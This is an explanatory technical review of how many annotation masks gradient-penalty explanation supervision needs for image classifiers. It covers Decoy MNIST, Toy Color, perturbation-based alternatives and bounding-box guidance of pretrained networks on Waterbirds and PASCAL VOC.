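# How much annotation mask-based explanation supervision needs, and how to reduce it

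## The gradient penalty and the masks it requires

Explanation supervision trains a machine-learning classifier on masks as well as labels. Each input, such as a photograph, has a correct label, and some or all inputs also have a mask that marks each pixel, word or other feature as relevant or irrelevant to that label. An extra term in the training objective compares the mask with a calculation of which features the model's output depends on, and adds a penalty where the two disagree.

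*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced the best-known term of this kind, a penalty on the model's input gradients. Researchers still use it. For example, *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) applied it to networks that classify photographs of people by gender. The penalty is easy to add to any differentiable model, but the masks are harder to provide because a person or an automated method has to make them.

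### Shortcuts and input gradients

A set of labelled examples usually fits more than one rule. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) retells a story about a father on a motorway bridge who points out passing sports cars to his son. After ten minutes, the boy calls an old red Beetle a sports car, explaining that all sports cars are red. Models trained on medical data have made a similar mistake. In one set of hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. Models trained on those records learned that asthma lowers the risk of death.

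Redness and asthma are both shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not in the conditions where the model will be used. A model that relies on a shortcut can be very accurate, and testing it on more data from the same source won't expose the problem, since the shortcut works there too.

The input gradient is one way to see which features a model is using. For an input with D features, it is a list of D numbers, each the derivative of the model's output with respect to one feature. In an image, a large number at a pixel means that slightly changing the pixel's brightness would change the output a lot, and a number near zero means that it would hardly matter. Laid out as an image, these numbers form a simple attribution map, a set of scores for how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction.

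Input gradients are fast to compute. On images of 784 pixels, Ross and colleagues needed about 0.00005 seconds to compute one, compared with 1.5 seconds for LIME, which perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the results. Speed matters because training needs a new gradient for every masked example at every step. But an input gradient only gives the slope at one point, and it can be close to zero when the model is very confident, even for features that the prediction depends on.

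### The 2017 loss

Suppose there are N training examples, D features and K classes. Let y<sub>nk</sub> be 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, let ŷ<sub>nk</sub> be the probability that the model assigns to that class, and let θ stand for the model's weights. The masks form an N-by-D annotation matrix A, in which A<sub>nd</sub> = 1 means that feature d should be irrelevant to the label of example n. The loss is

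$$
L = E + \lambda_1 R + \lambda_2 W
$$

Here E is the cost of wrong answers, R is the cost of wrong reasons, and W is the weight-decay term. Add up the K log-probabilities that the model gives for example n, and let g<sub>nd</sub> be the derivative of that sum with respect to feature d. Then

$$
E = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\,\log \hat{y}_{nk}, \qquad R = \sum_{n,d} \left(A_{nd}\, g_{nd}\right)^2, \qquad W = \sum_i \theta_i^2
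$$

The first term is cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives the correct class a lower probability. The second is based on the gradient of the summed log-probabilities, and adds up the squares of the entries that the mask marks as irrelevant. With λ<sub>1</sub> at 1,000, a marked pixel whose derivative is 0.1 adds 10 to the loss, while one whose derivative is 0.01 adds only 0.1. Unmarked pixels add nothing to this term. The third term keeps the weights small.

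Ross and colleagues penalised the gradients of log-probabilities because this worked best in practice. These gradients are more even within each class's region than gradients of the plain probabilities, which are sharpest near the boundary between two classes.

If a row of A contains only zeros, the second term is zero for that example and the model learns from its label alone, so only some of the examples need masks. Ross and colleagues changed the rule that a small network learned on toy images by masking a small part of the data. As a sanity check, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, trained a network with all-zero masks on every image. Its accuracy changed by 1.0 percentage point, with a standard deviation of 2.8, so the empty masks had no detectable effect.

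A matrix of ones penalises every gradient equally, so it carries no information about which features matter. It acts as general smoothing, making the output change less when any part of the input changes. Smoothing alone can improve performance on new data, as Drucker and Le Cun showed in 1992, and Ross's thesis uses it as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error. Researchers who credit gains to masks therefore have to rule out smoothing as the cause.

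Weight decay complicates that question, because it also smooths the model and the penalty seems to need it. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) call the penalty Grad-Reg. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, they trained a small network on points with two features, the second of which it was supposed to ignore. Without weight decay, the class boundary did not depend on the second feature at any training point, as the penalty requires, but it curved between the points. Strong weight decay straightened it, but weight decay also weakens the model's response to features it should use. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, suspect that weight decay, rather than the mask term, may account for most of the effect of many earlier methods, or at least that those methods need it.

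Researchers usually set λ<sub>1</sub>, the weight on the mask term, by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on validation data, a held-out part of the same dataset. This fails when the validation data share the shortcut, because a model that exploits the shortcut scores well on them, so the procedure can choose a penalty too weak to have any effect. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ<sub>1</sub> until the cross-entropy and the mask term are roughly equal in size. In their experiments, test accuracy was also highest in this range, and being off by a factor of ten made no significant difference. When λ<sub>1</sub> is far above this range, the cross-entropy becomes negligible and the model does no better than guessing.

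The balance is a better guide than any particular value of λ<sub>1</sub>. Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000, while Friedrich and colleagues settled on 10 for a different network on the same kind of images. They chose 10 by searching for the best *test* accuracy, which they acknowledge someone with real data and no shortcut-free test set couldn't do. Their results therefore somewhat understate the difficulty of tuning, although the 2017 penalty was the least sensitive to λ<sub>1</sub> of the five loss-based methods they compared.

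### "Ignore this" and "use only this"

In the matrix A, a 1 marks a part of the input that the model should ignore. Many existing datasets instead mark the only part it should use, with a box or outline around the labelled object. These masks are simple to invert, but without that step the loss would train the model to ignore the object. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) starts from a mask M that is 1 inside the object's bounding box, and replaces A in the 2017 loss with 1 − M. Satriani and colleagues took outlines of people from COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs, and set A to 0 inside the person and 1 everywhere else.

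The two kinds of mask also require different knowledge. An "ignore this" mask usually targets a shortcut that someone has already found, and it leaves the rest of the image unconstrained. A "use only this" mask penalises reliance on anything outside the object, so it can suppress background shortcuts that nobody has noticed, but not shortcuts inside the outline. For example, the person outlines in COCO include clothing, so a network trained with them can still use clothes to predict gender.

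With either kind of mask, the loss could in principle shrink the gradients of irrelevant features or enlarge those of relevant ones. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant features, for which the target is zero. Nobody knows in advance how large a relevant feature's gradient should be, and it should often be small when the input is far from the class boundary. Friedrich and colleagues add that people usually find it easier to point out a wrong reason than to specify the right one.

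Experiments mostly support the choice. Friedrich and colleagues compared the penalty with HINT, a method that rewards attribution on the relevant region, on pictures of clothing with a planted shortcut. The penalty reached 89.4% test accuracy, while HINT reached 58.2%, no better than an untreated network at 58.3%. HINT reached 96.6% on handwritten digits, so rewards can work. But a loss that only rewards attribution inside a region does not directly discourage the model from using a shortcut outside it. The penalty discourages the model from using one feature without specifying which to use instead, so the model may settle on a second shortcut.

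### Decoy MNIST with every image masked

Ross and colleagues built Decoy MNIST, a test case that later papers have often reused. It adds a 4-by-4 grey swatch to a randomly chosen corner of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in 28-by-28-pixel greyscale. In the training images, the swatch's shade is 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so every 0 has a swatch of shade 255 and every 9 has one of shade 30. In the test images, the shade is random.

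On ordinary MNIST, their small network (two hidden layers, of 50 and 30 units) reached 98% training accuracy and 96% test accuracy. With the swatches, training accuracy rose to 99.6% and test accuracy fell to 55%. Anyone who checked only training accuracy would have thought the network had improved. Ross and colleagues then set A to 1 on the swatch pixels of every training image, and test accuracy returned to its level on ordinary MNIST.

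Later reruns agree that the penalty improves accuracy but differ on how fully it recovers. Friedrich and colleagues used a small convolutional network, a type designed for images, with a mask for every training image. Accuracy rose from 78.9% to 98.8%, matching the same network's score when there are no swatches. Ghitu and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer, and the 2017 penalty raised its accuracy from 63.9% to 92.2%. Their own variant, which also keeps the masked gradients small in a neighbourhood around each training image, reached 97.0%. The 2017 penalty can therefore leave a sizeable gap even when masks are plentiful, and how much accuracy it recovers probably depends on the network and the tuning.

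The masks in all of these experiments are perfect and take no annotation effort, because the program that draws each swatch also sets its position. Any overlap between the swatch and the digit is negligible. Decoy MNIST is good evidence that the penalty can work, but it provides little evidence of how much annotation effort that would take on real data.

### Measuring whether the model changed

Average accuracy can hide a model's reliance on a shortcut, so many studies also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. This is usually the subgroup where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Rao and colleagues use Waterbirds-100, whose training photographs show waterbirds only against water and landbirds only against land. The test photographs mix the two. A network trained without masks classified 68.7% of the test images correctly, but only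 43.4% of the waterbirds on land. In the Decoy MNIST rerun by Ghitu and colleagues, worst-group accuracy rose from 22.4% without masks to 85.4% with the 2017 penalty and 94.7% with their variant.

Two other measures score the attribution map instead of the predictions. The energy score, or EPG (for "energy-based pointing game"), is the share of positive attribution that falls inside the relevant region. If M<sub>i</sub> is 1 for relevant pixels and 0 for the rest, and S<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup> is the positive part of the attribution at pixel i, then

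$$
\mathrm{EPG} = \frac{\sum_i M_i\, S_i^{+}}{\sum_i S_i^{+}}
$$

Intersection over union, or IoU, measures overlap. It first turns the attribution map into a yes-or-no map B by applying a threshold, then divides the number of pixels in both B and the relevant region by the number in either:

$$
\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap M|}{|B \cup M|}
$$

The energy score and IoU can differ sharply. Suppose a box around a bird covers 100 pixels, and all of the attribution sits on 20 of them, on the bird's head. The energy score is a perfect 1.0, but IoU is only 0.2 because the attribution doesn't fill the box. Filling the box isn't obviously desirable, since it normally includes some background. Rao and colleagues also use the negative of the energy score as a training loss, which they call the energy loss.

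Scores based on attribution need some caution, because a model can improve on the attribution method used in training without changing as much as the score suggests. Friedrich and colleagues measured how much of the swatch area had attribution above a threshold. The penalty cut this from 23.1% to 0.0% when measured with input gradients, but only from 59.8% to 32.1% when measured with LIME, which played no part in the training. On photographs of skin lesions, the input-gradient figure halved while test accuracy stayed at about 88%. Accuracy on shortcut-free test data is the stronger evidence where such data exist.

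### The total burden

The work that the penalty asks of people comes to

**total burden = (number of masks × cost of each mask) + cost of discovering the shortcut**

On Decoy MNIST the last two quantities are practically zero, because the researchers planted the shortcut and a program wrote the masks. Drawing masks by hand for MNIST's 60,000 training images would take about 167 hours at, say, ten seconds each. Annotators can save time by masking fewer images or drawing rougher masks, and a simple rule can mask a shortcut in every image if it always appears in the same form. The penalty also adds computing time, though this is a smaller concern for a network of this size. In tests by Friedrich and colleagues, it raised training time from 96 to 492 seconds.

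Experiments most often leave out the work of discovering the shortcut. Heo and colleagues say that masks are usually designed to cancel a known shortcut, and the method of Ghitu and colleagues also assumes that someone has identified the irrelevant features. Ghitu and colleagues warn that when a dataset contains several shortcuts, suppressing some of them can make a model rely more on the others. Skin-lesion images provide a possible example. When Friedrich and colleagues penalised the coloured patches that appear beside some harmless lesions, the new attribution maps highlighted the dark corners of the photographs, a possible shortcut that they hadn't known about. Removing it too would take a second set of masks.

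Ross and colleagues proposed a way to automate part of the search. They train a model, mark the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant, train a second model that has to avoid them, and repeat. On Decoy MNIST, one round was enough to recover ordinary accuracy without any human masks. A person still has to decide which of the resulting models relies on the right features.

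## How many annotated examples change what a small network learns

In 2017, Ross and colleagues used tiny artificial images to test how many masks the penalty needs to change the rule a network learns. It took about 1,000 masked images in one version of the experiment and only 50 in another. The two versions differed in how they fed the masked images to the network during training.

### Two rules that fit the same images

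The Toy Color dataset consists of 5-by-5-pixel images in four colours. In class 1, the four corner pixels all have the same colour, and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. In class 2, neither is true. A network can classify every image correctly by using only the corners or only the top row, and both rules fit the labels equally well.

Even so, the network (the same small design as for Decoy MNIST) learned the corner rule every time Ross and colleagues trained it from new random weights. They then set A to 1 on the corner pixels of some training images, and varied λ<sub>1</sub> and the number of masked images. They used gradients to check which rule the network had learned, because both rules give the same answer on every image and so can't be told apart by accuracy. For 1,000 test images, they picked out the gradient entries at least 67% as large as the largest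 one, and measured what fraction fell in the corners and what fraction in the top row.

As λ<sub>1</sub> and the number of masks rose, the large entries moved gradually from the corners to the top row. Over a wide range of settings, the network used a hybrid of both rules. Too few masks can therefore leave the network partly dependent on the shortcut.

The network needed on the order of 1,000 masked images, or 5% of the dataset, to switch fully to the top-row rule. It trained on minibatches, small random groups of examples that each produce one weight update. When Ross and colleagues made sure every minibatch included masked images, 50 were consistently enough, which they reported as 0.2% of the dataset.

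These numbers come from one network and one artificial dataset, and Ross repeats them unchanged in the 2018 thesis. The penalty acts on the same quantity used to measure success, and the experiment didn't include a test of accuracy on images where the two rules disagree.

### Why 50 masks could replace 1,000

Ross and colleagues don't explain the 20-fold gap, but a rough calculation that is not from their paper accounts for much of it. If 1,000 images are 5% of the dataset, it contains about 20,000, and they trained on it in minibatches of 256. With 50 masked images scattered at random, the average batch contains 256 × 50 / 20,000 = 0.64 of them, and the chance that a batch contains none is about 0.9975<sup>256</sup>, or 53%. So the mask term is zero in roughly half of the updates. Only the labels affect the weights in those updates, and training on labels alone leads to the corner rule.

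| Arrangement | Masked images per batch | Batches with none | Masked images used per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, scattered at random | 0.64 | about 53% | 50 |
| 1,000, scattered at random | 12.8 | almost none | 1,000 |
| 50, all in every batch | 50 | none | about 3,900 |

If every batch includes all 50 masked images, the network trains on each of them 78 times per pass instead of once. This increases the weight of the mask term about 78-fold, as raising λ<sub>1</sub> would. The term then has about four times as much weight as it would with 1,000 scattered masks, so the comparison between 50 and 1,000 masks isn't at equal penalty strength.

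The penalty also became steadier, because every update now included it. This could matter because Ross and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimisation method that divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. An occasional batch with a very large mask term raises that average and shrinks the steps that follow, so occasional large penalties may change the weights less than a steady penalty with the same total.

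Their experiment doesn't separate the strength of the mask term from its steadiness, and they don't say how many masked images each batch contained. If it was one, the mask term had only 1.6 times the weight it has under random scattering, and steadiness would have to explain most of the gain. Their results for different values of λ<sub>1</sub> also weakly suggest that steadiness matters. If only strength mattered, a few dozen scattered masks should have been enough at a high enough λ<sub>1</sub>, yet they still put the requirement at about 1,000. This evidence is weak because a very high λ<sub>1</sub> makes the mask term outweigh the labels whenever a batch contains a masked image. A cleaner test would put all 50 masked images in every batch and divide λ<sub>1</sub> by 78. If the network still switched rules, steadiness would be the main cause.

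In either case, the change takes no extra annotation time, so someone with only a few masks should put some in every batch before annotating more.

### One mask is enough for a linear model

Every mask in Toy Color marks the same four corners, so a person would need the instruction only once. A linear classifier would too, provided it is confident about the masked example. Suppose that a two-class model assigns class 1 the probability p = σ(w·x + b), where σ is the logistic function, w is a list of weights with one per feature, and b is a constant. The 2017 penalty uses the gradient of the summed log-probabilities, which is

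$$
\nabla_x\left[\log p + \log(1-p)\right] = (1-p)\,w - p\,w = (1-2p)\,w
$$

The mask term for example n is therefore

$$
R_n = (1-2p_n)^2 \sum_d A_{nd}\, w_d^2
$$

If the model is confident, with p at 0.99, the factor in front is 0.96. The term is then nearly the sum of the squared weights on the masked features, so it acts as weight decay on those features alone. A linear model uses the same weights for every input, so pushing w<sub>d</sub> to zero on one masked example removes feature d from the model everywhere. If p is 0.5, the term is zero whatever the weights are, and a mask on that example has no effect.

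The formula also helps explain why penalising log-probabilities worked best for Ross and colleagues. The gradient of the plain probability is p(1 − p)w, which at p = 0.99 is only about a hundredth as large. Because the penalty squares the gradient, it would be about 10,000 times weaker on the examples the model is surest about.

In a linear model, adding masks has nearly the same effect as increasing λ<sub>1</sub>, because the extra masks strengthen the penalty without adding new information. Ten confidently classified examples with the same mask produce about the same penalty as one example with λ<sub>1</sub> ten times higher.

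### How a network can pass at every masked point

Hidden layers change this because they let the gradient differ from one input to the next. The penalty applies to the slope only at the masked examples, so a function can be flat at all of them and rise in between.

Decoy MNIST makes it easy to construct an example. The swatches in its training images come in ten shades, 30, 55, 80 and so on up to 255. Suppose that a network computes the following function of the shade s and uses it to identify the digit:

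$$
g(s) = s - \frac{25}{2\pi}\,\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi (s-30)}{25}\right)
$$

At each of the ten shades the sine is zero, so g(s) = s and the network can identify the digit perfectly. The slope of g is 1 − cos(2π(s − 30)/25), which is also zero at all ten shades, so the mask term would be zero even with a mask on every training image, and the network would still rely entirely on the swatch.

Whether training finds such a function depends on the network and on how strongly weight decay favours simple functions. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. This makes the networks piecewise linear, so the gradient is constant within a region of the input space and can jump at the region's border. A mask on one image constrains the network throughout that image's region but affects other regions only through shared weights. More masks therefore help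 by constraining more regions, even when they all mark the same pixels.

Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, bound how far a constraint carries over to new inputs. Suppose the constraint is that the gradient on masked features stays below some limit, and count a failure as 1 and a success as 0. If a model meets the constraint on k randomly chosen examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its failure rate on new inputs is at most

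$$
2R_k(\mathcal{G}) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2k}}
$$

The first term contains the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the available models could fit random noise on k examples, so it is larger for more flexible networks. With δ at 0.05, the second term is 0.21 for 50 masks and 0.05 for 1,000. Bounds like this are usually very loose for neural networks, and the first term may be large enough to make this one useless.

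However, the bound depends on the number of examples with masks, not on the size of the dataset. The annotated fraction matters because it sets how often images with masks appear in randomly drawn batches, but it mostly stops mattering if every batch includes some. The 5% and 0.2% in Toy Color are therefore poor guides to the fraction that a larger or smaller dataset would need.

### Smoothing the network or perturbing the masked features

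Heo and colleagues analysed this problem for regression with two features, the second of which is a shortcut. They treat the learned function f as a draw from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, with mean zero and covariance

$$
k(x,\tilde{x}) = \exp\!\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{2} \frac{(x_i-\tilde{x}_i)^2}{2\theta_i^2}\right)
$$

The length scales θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub> are the distances along each feature at which the function's values become nearly unrelated, so longer length scales mean smoother functions. Each θ<sub>i</sub><sup>−2</sup> has a Gamma prior with parameters α and β and mean α/β, so a small α/β favors long length scales and smooths strongly.

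Their first theorem gives the gradient penalty ideal conditions, in which ∂f/∂x<sub>2</sub> is exactly zero at every training point. Changing the shortcut feature by δ still changes the output, with a lower bound of

$$
f(x+[0,\delta]^T) - f(x) \;\ge\; \frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\!\left(x_1^2x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2x_2^5\right)
$$

where Θ gives the rate of growth without its constants. To keep this change small, α/β has to be small, so the penalty acts globally only when the function is strongly smoothed. In a Gaussian process, one could smooth the shortcut feature alone, but weight decay in a neural network can't be aimed at one feature.

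A companion result covers two-layer ReLU networks whose gradients with respect to the irrelevant features are zero at all training points. When an input moves away from a training point along those features, the change in output grows with the distance moved times the sum of the squared weights, which weight decay limits.

Instead of penalising slopes, Heo and colleagues propose changing the masked features during training and requiring the network to give the right label anyway. If m is a mask with 1 on irrelevant features and ℓ is the ordinary classification loss, they minimise

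$$
\sum_n \left\{ \ell\big(f(x_n),y_n\big) + a \max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n + \epsilon\odot m_n),y_n\big) \right\}
$$

where a sets the weight of the second term and κ limits how far each masked feature can move. Computing the exact maximum is impractical, so they try random noise, a step-by-step search for the worst change, and interval bounds, which calculate a range that must contain the output for every allowed change.

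Their second theorem bounds the effect of the shortcut from above when training uses perturbations:

$$
\left|f(x+[0,\delta]^T) - f(x)\right| \;\le\; 2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max} f_{\max}
$$

C is the largest distance, along the shortcut feature, from any input to the nearest input on which the trained model has a low loss. The other new terms are the largest distance from any input to a training point along that feature, and the largest value of f. Smoothing still helps, but it is no longer the only option, because better perturbation training can reduce C. In Heo and colleagues' two-feature illustration, interval bounds produced a nearly straight class boundary without the strong weight decay that the gradient penalty needed.

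Neither theorem establishes how many masks are enough. The first assumes zero shortcut gradients at every training point, so it describes a limit that remains even with full annotation. The second takes C as given and doesn't prove that perturbation training will make it small.

Perturbation also becomes less effective when many features are irrelevant. In another result from Heo and colleagues, D irrelevant features all equal the target, and one relevant feature equals the target plus noise of variance 1/K. Training adds independent random noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant feature. The best linear model then gives the relevant feature a weight of K/(K + D). If K is 10, the weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant feature but only 0.02 with 392 (half the pixels in an MNIST image), because the added noise averages out across so many features and their mean still predicts the target well. This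 calculation applies to random noise. For interval bounds, Ghitu and colleagues show that the guarantee on the combined size of a linear model's irrelevant weights loosens with the square root of their number.

The two approaches fail in different ways, and combining them worked much better than either alone. Heo and colleagues built a harder Decoy MNIST in which the decoy fills half of the image and randomly swaps sides with the digit:

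| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 15.1% | 10.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Interval bounds | 68.1% | 47.6% |
| Both | 96.9% | 95.0% |

The gradients suggest why. With the penalty alone, the typical gradient on the decoy was only 0.0023, but that was still about a quarter of the gradient on the digit. The penalty had flattened the network's response to almost everything. With interval bounds alone, the decoy's gradient was 6.7, which is far from zero but only 5% of the digit's.

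### Experiments with fewer masks

Heo and colleagues left the study of incomplete masks to future work. Friedrich and colleagues had already tried masks that covered only the lower half of each Decoy MNIST swatch. Ghitu and colleagues, including two of Heo's co-authors, later varied the share of images with masks.

In their first experiment, Ghitu and colleagues varied the share of images with masks and kept all other training settings at their best values. Surprisingly, this share made almost no difference to worst-group accuracy for any method that used weight decay. Changing the amount of weight decay, by contrast, quickly reduced accuracy on Decoy MNIST. On skin images with larger swatches, having fewer masks slightly reduced accuracy for most methods.

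One explanation is that weight decay smooths the network enough for a few masks to act everywhere, as the first theorem suggests. Ghitu and colleagues suspected instead that weight decay itself produced most of the benefit, so they repeated the experiment with weight decay reduced in proportion to the share of masks. This time, the 2017 penalty and interval bounds got worse quickly as masks became scarcer. But because the experiment reduced masks and weight decay together, it doesn't show how much of the decline came from having fewer masks.

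The version of their own method that computes an upper bound on gradient changes around each masked image gives clearer evidence. It used no weight decay, and its worst-group accuracy on Decoy MNIST held up at every share of masks except zero. A stronger constraint at each masked image seems able to make up for having fewer masks. This version may be hard to use elsewhere, though, because its accuracy dropped rapidly when they changed the number of layers.

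A small number of masks also worked in *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). The network, which has probability distributions in place of fixed weights, trained on a version of Decoy MNIST with a swatch in each corner. Its accuracy was 98.7% on ordinary digits and 72.5% with the swatches. Fine-tuning with feedback on 189 of the 54,000 training images, about 0.4%, cut the gap to 1.7 points. The swatches are always in the same places, so one mask fits every image, as in Toy Color. A shortcut that moves around or changes its appearance could easily need more.

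### Masks as a substitute for labels

Masks might also let a network learn from fewer labelled examples. Ross and colleagues tested this on Toy Color by training on datasets of different sizes with four kinds of mask, rebalancing λ<sub>1</sub> each time.

With a mask over everything but the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples. Without masks, it needed almost 10,000, so each masked example replaced roughly 100 labelled ones. Under this mask, the penalty applies to all but 12 of an image's 75 input values (25 pixels in three colour channels). Masking the top-middle pixels, or everything except them, also improved accuracy with the same amount of data.

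Masking only the corners reduced accuracy until the dataset was large enough. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn, because three pixels can all have different colours in 24 ways, while four corners can match in only four. Shortcuts are often the easier rule to learn, so masking one can increase the number of labels the network needs.

Pukdee and colleagues explain both effects in terms of the set of models that remain possible. A constraint on gradients shrinks this set, so it takes fewer labels to choose a good model from it. But if the constraint also excludes the most accurate models, the result can be worse. They calculate the benefit for linear models with inputs spread evenly over a sphere. If the constraint keeps the weights within an angle τ of the right direction, the complexity of the remaining models is at most

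$$
\frac{B}{\sqrt{n}}\left(q\sin\tau + \frac{1-q}{2}\right), \qquad q = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{d}\,\sin\tau}{\sqrt{2}}\right)
$$

where B limits the size of the weights, n is the number of labelled examples, d is the number of features, and erf is the standard error function. The usual bound without the constraint is B/√n. For 784 features and an angle of 6 degrees, the bracket works out at about 0.11, so the same bound needs roughly 90 times fewer labels. That is a best case, because knowing the direction of the whole gradient is far more informative than knowing which features to ignore.

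The large saving on Toy Color hasn't carried over to other small datasets. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, trained convolutional networks on simple drawings in which a small box marks the deciding region. One task separates foxes with triangular heads from cats with round ones, and the other separates triangles that point up from those that don't. They then tested the networks on altered shapes that follow the same rules. Each figure is the average accuracy of 30 networks:

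| Training drawings | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Their two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foxes and cats, 50 | 58.7% | 61.6% | 77.2% |
| Foxes and cats, 100 | 62.3% | 60.6% | 81.3% |
| Foxes and cats, 1,000 | 84.6% | 82.2% | 91.6% |
| Triangles, 10 | 56.1% | 56.5% | 71.0% |
| Triangles, 50 | 71.3% | 59.6% | 83.3% |
| Triangles, 100 | 67.3% | 60.5% | 85.5% |

Overall, the gradient penalty did no better than labels alone, and on triangles it sometimes did much worse. Tao and Shokri argue that the label loss and the mask term can pull the weights in opposite directions, leaving the network stuck at a poor solution. The type of network probably matters too. The Toy Color network has separate first-layer weights for every pixel, so it can ignore a masked pixel by setting that pixel's weights to zero. A convolutional layer can't do this because it uses the same weights at every position.

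Their own method avoids the conflict by alternating between two steps. One trains the whole network on labels. The other gives the network only the marked region and trains an extra layer to make the full image's features resemble those of that region. The masks therefore contained useful information that the gradient penalty did not use.

Tao and Shokri also tried providing masks for only five of 50 training triangles, the five that belonged to the rarer class. Accuracy on the altered shapes was 61.8%, compared with 57.3% with labels alone and 79.9% with masks for all 50.

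## How small an annotated fraction suffices in pretrained image models

The small networks in the previous experiments start from random weights and learn only from one dataset. Many practical image classifiers instead start from a network pretrained on a large general collection, usually ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Developers then fine-tune this network by training it further on the images of interest, and they can add masks or boxes at this stage.

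In pretrained networks, annotating 1% of the images with bounding boxes has been enough to change attribution maps greatly. It has also improved predictions on images where a shortcut misleads the model, but by much less, and most of the mistakes remained.

### Boxes on 25 photographs

Rao and colleagues varied the annotated fraction on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of everyday photographs of 20 kinds of object, often several to a picture. They used a B-cos network, a version of ResNet-50 designed so that each prediction breaks down into contributions from individual pixels. The network had already been trained on ImageNet and then on VOC's labels. The researchers trained it for 50 more passes with boxes on 1%, 10% or all of the training images.

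With boxes on 1% of the images, or 25 photographs, the energy score rose by up to 23.0 percentage points, with a drop of 0.3 points in F1, a measure of classification accuracy that counts both missed objects and false detections. Boxes on 10% of the images gave nearly the same results as full annotation. IoU, which also requires attribution to fill the box, improved by only 1.4 points, with a drop of 2.5 points in F1.

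Rao and colleagues raised the weight of the box term as they removed boxes, so that the term would not become negligible. For the energy loss, the weights they tried with few annotations were 100 times their usual ones. Their results bear on whether a mask term has to be steady as well as strong, a question raised by Toy Color. They trained in batches of 64, so if the 25 annotated photographs were shuffled in with the rest, about 53% of the batches contained none of them, the same share as with 50 scattered masks in Toy Color. The attribution maps still improved. In a pretrained network, a heavier weight therefore seems able to make up for the mask term's absence from many batches, at least when the goal is to move attribution.

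The figure of 25 photographs understates the annotation needed in two ways. Rao and colleagues used F1, energy score and IoU on validation images to compare training checkpoints and three weights for the box term. Energy score and IoU can't be computed without boxes, so the validation images needed boxes too. Someone with only 25 boxes would have to choose the weight another way. The B-cos network was also a favourable case. With full annotation, it reached an energy score of 71.7% at an F1 of 79.4%, while the best energy score for an ordinary ResNet-50 guided at the same layer was 55.8%, at an F1 of 69.0%.

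Sauter, Miletić and colleagues reran much of this work in *A Reproducibility Study* (2024), but tested small annotated fractions on COCO instead of VOC. Annotating only some of the images again raised the energy score, although the trend was less clear. With 10% of the images annotated, the rise in energy score and the fall in F1 were both larger than the trend would suggest. This irregularity could be due to chance, since they ran each experiment once, or to the change of dataset. They couldn't check the IoU results because the original code didn't include the thresholds.

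### Better maps and better predictions

A network can get a higher energy score on VOC or COCO without becoming more accurate, because background shortcuts usually still work on the test photographs. Rao and colleagues found that energy score and F1 traded off overall, although both improved in some networks, including one that gained 7.2 points of energy score and 1.4 points of F1 with full annotation.

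Some of the lost context is probably useful. Sauter and colleagues showed people six objects, each cropped from a photograph, asked what they were, and then showed the whole photographs. People changed their answers 99 times, and 80% of those changes were from wrong to right. The researchers chose photographs where context should matter, so the result doesn't establish how often context matters in general.

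The energy score also depends on the size of the box, because a box that covers most of the photograph contains most of the attribution whichever parts of the image the network uses. On COCO, Sauter and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.82 between box size and energy score. Box size does not make a comparison between two networks on the same images unfair, but a high score on a dataset of close-ups is by itself only weak evidence that a network relies on the object.

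As on Decoy MNIST, the attribution map may also change more than the network does. *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (2023) raises this problem for any correction through a single explanation method. Accuracy on images where the shortcut misleads is a better test of the correction than the attribution map.

### Waterbirds-100 with boxes on 1% of the images

Waterbirds-100 provides such a test because its test images include birds on mismatched backgrounds, a combination that never appears in training. Rao and colleagues put boxes around the birds in a random 1% of the training images. They chose the final checkpoint by accuracy on validation images that share the shortcut, as a developer without shortcut-free data would have to do.

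They reported accuracy on images of waterbirds on land as worst-group accuracy. For the B-cos network, it rose from 43.4% to 56.1% with the energy loss, and to 51.1% with the L1 loss, which pushes attribution to fill the box evenly. Sauter and colleagues had to rewrite the code for this experiment. Their single run gave very similar results, with accuracy rising from 40.5% to 55.0% with the energy loss and to 52.1% with the L1 loss.

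Before guidance, the network misclassified 56.6% of the waterbirds on land. Guidance with the energy loss reduced this to 43.9%, which left about 78% of the original errors, or 76% in the reproduction. The guided network misclassified 3.4% of waterbirds on water.

The full results by group are less favourable still, because waterbirds on land weren't actually the worst group for this network. It did worse on landbirds on water, and the boxes hardly helped there:

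| Network and guidance | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, no boxes | 37.2% | 43.4% | 68.7% |
| B-cos, energy loss on input pixels | 40.4% | 56.1% | 71.2% |
| B-cos, L1 loss on input pixels | 37.0% | 51.1% | 69.5% |
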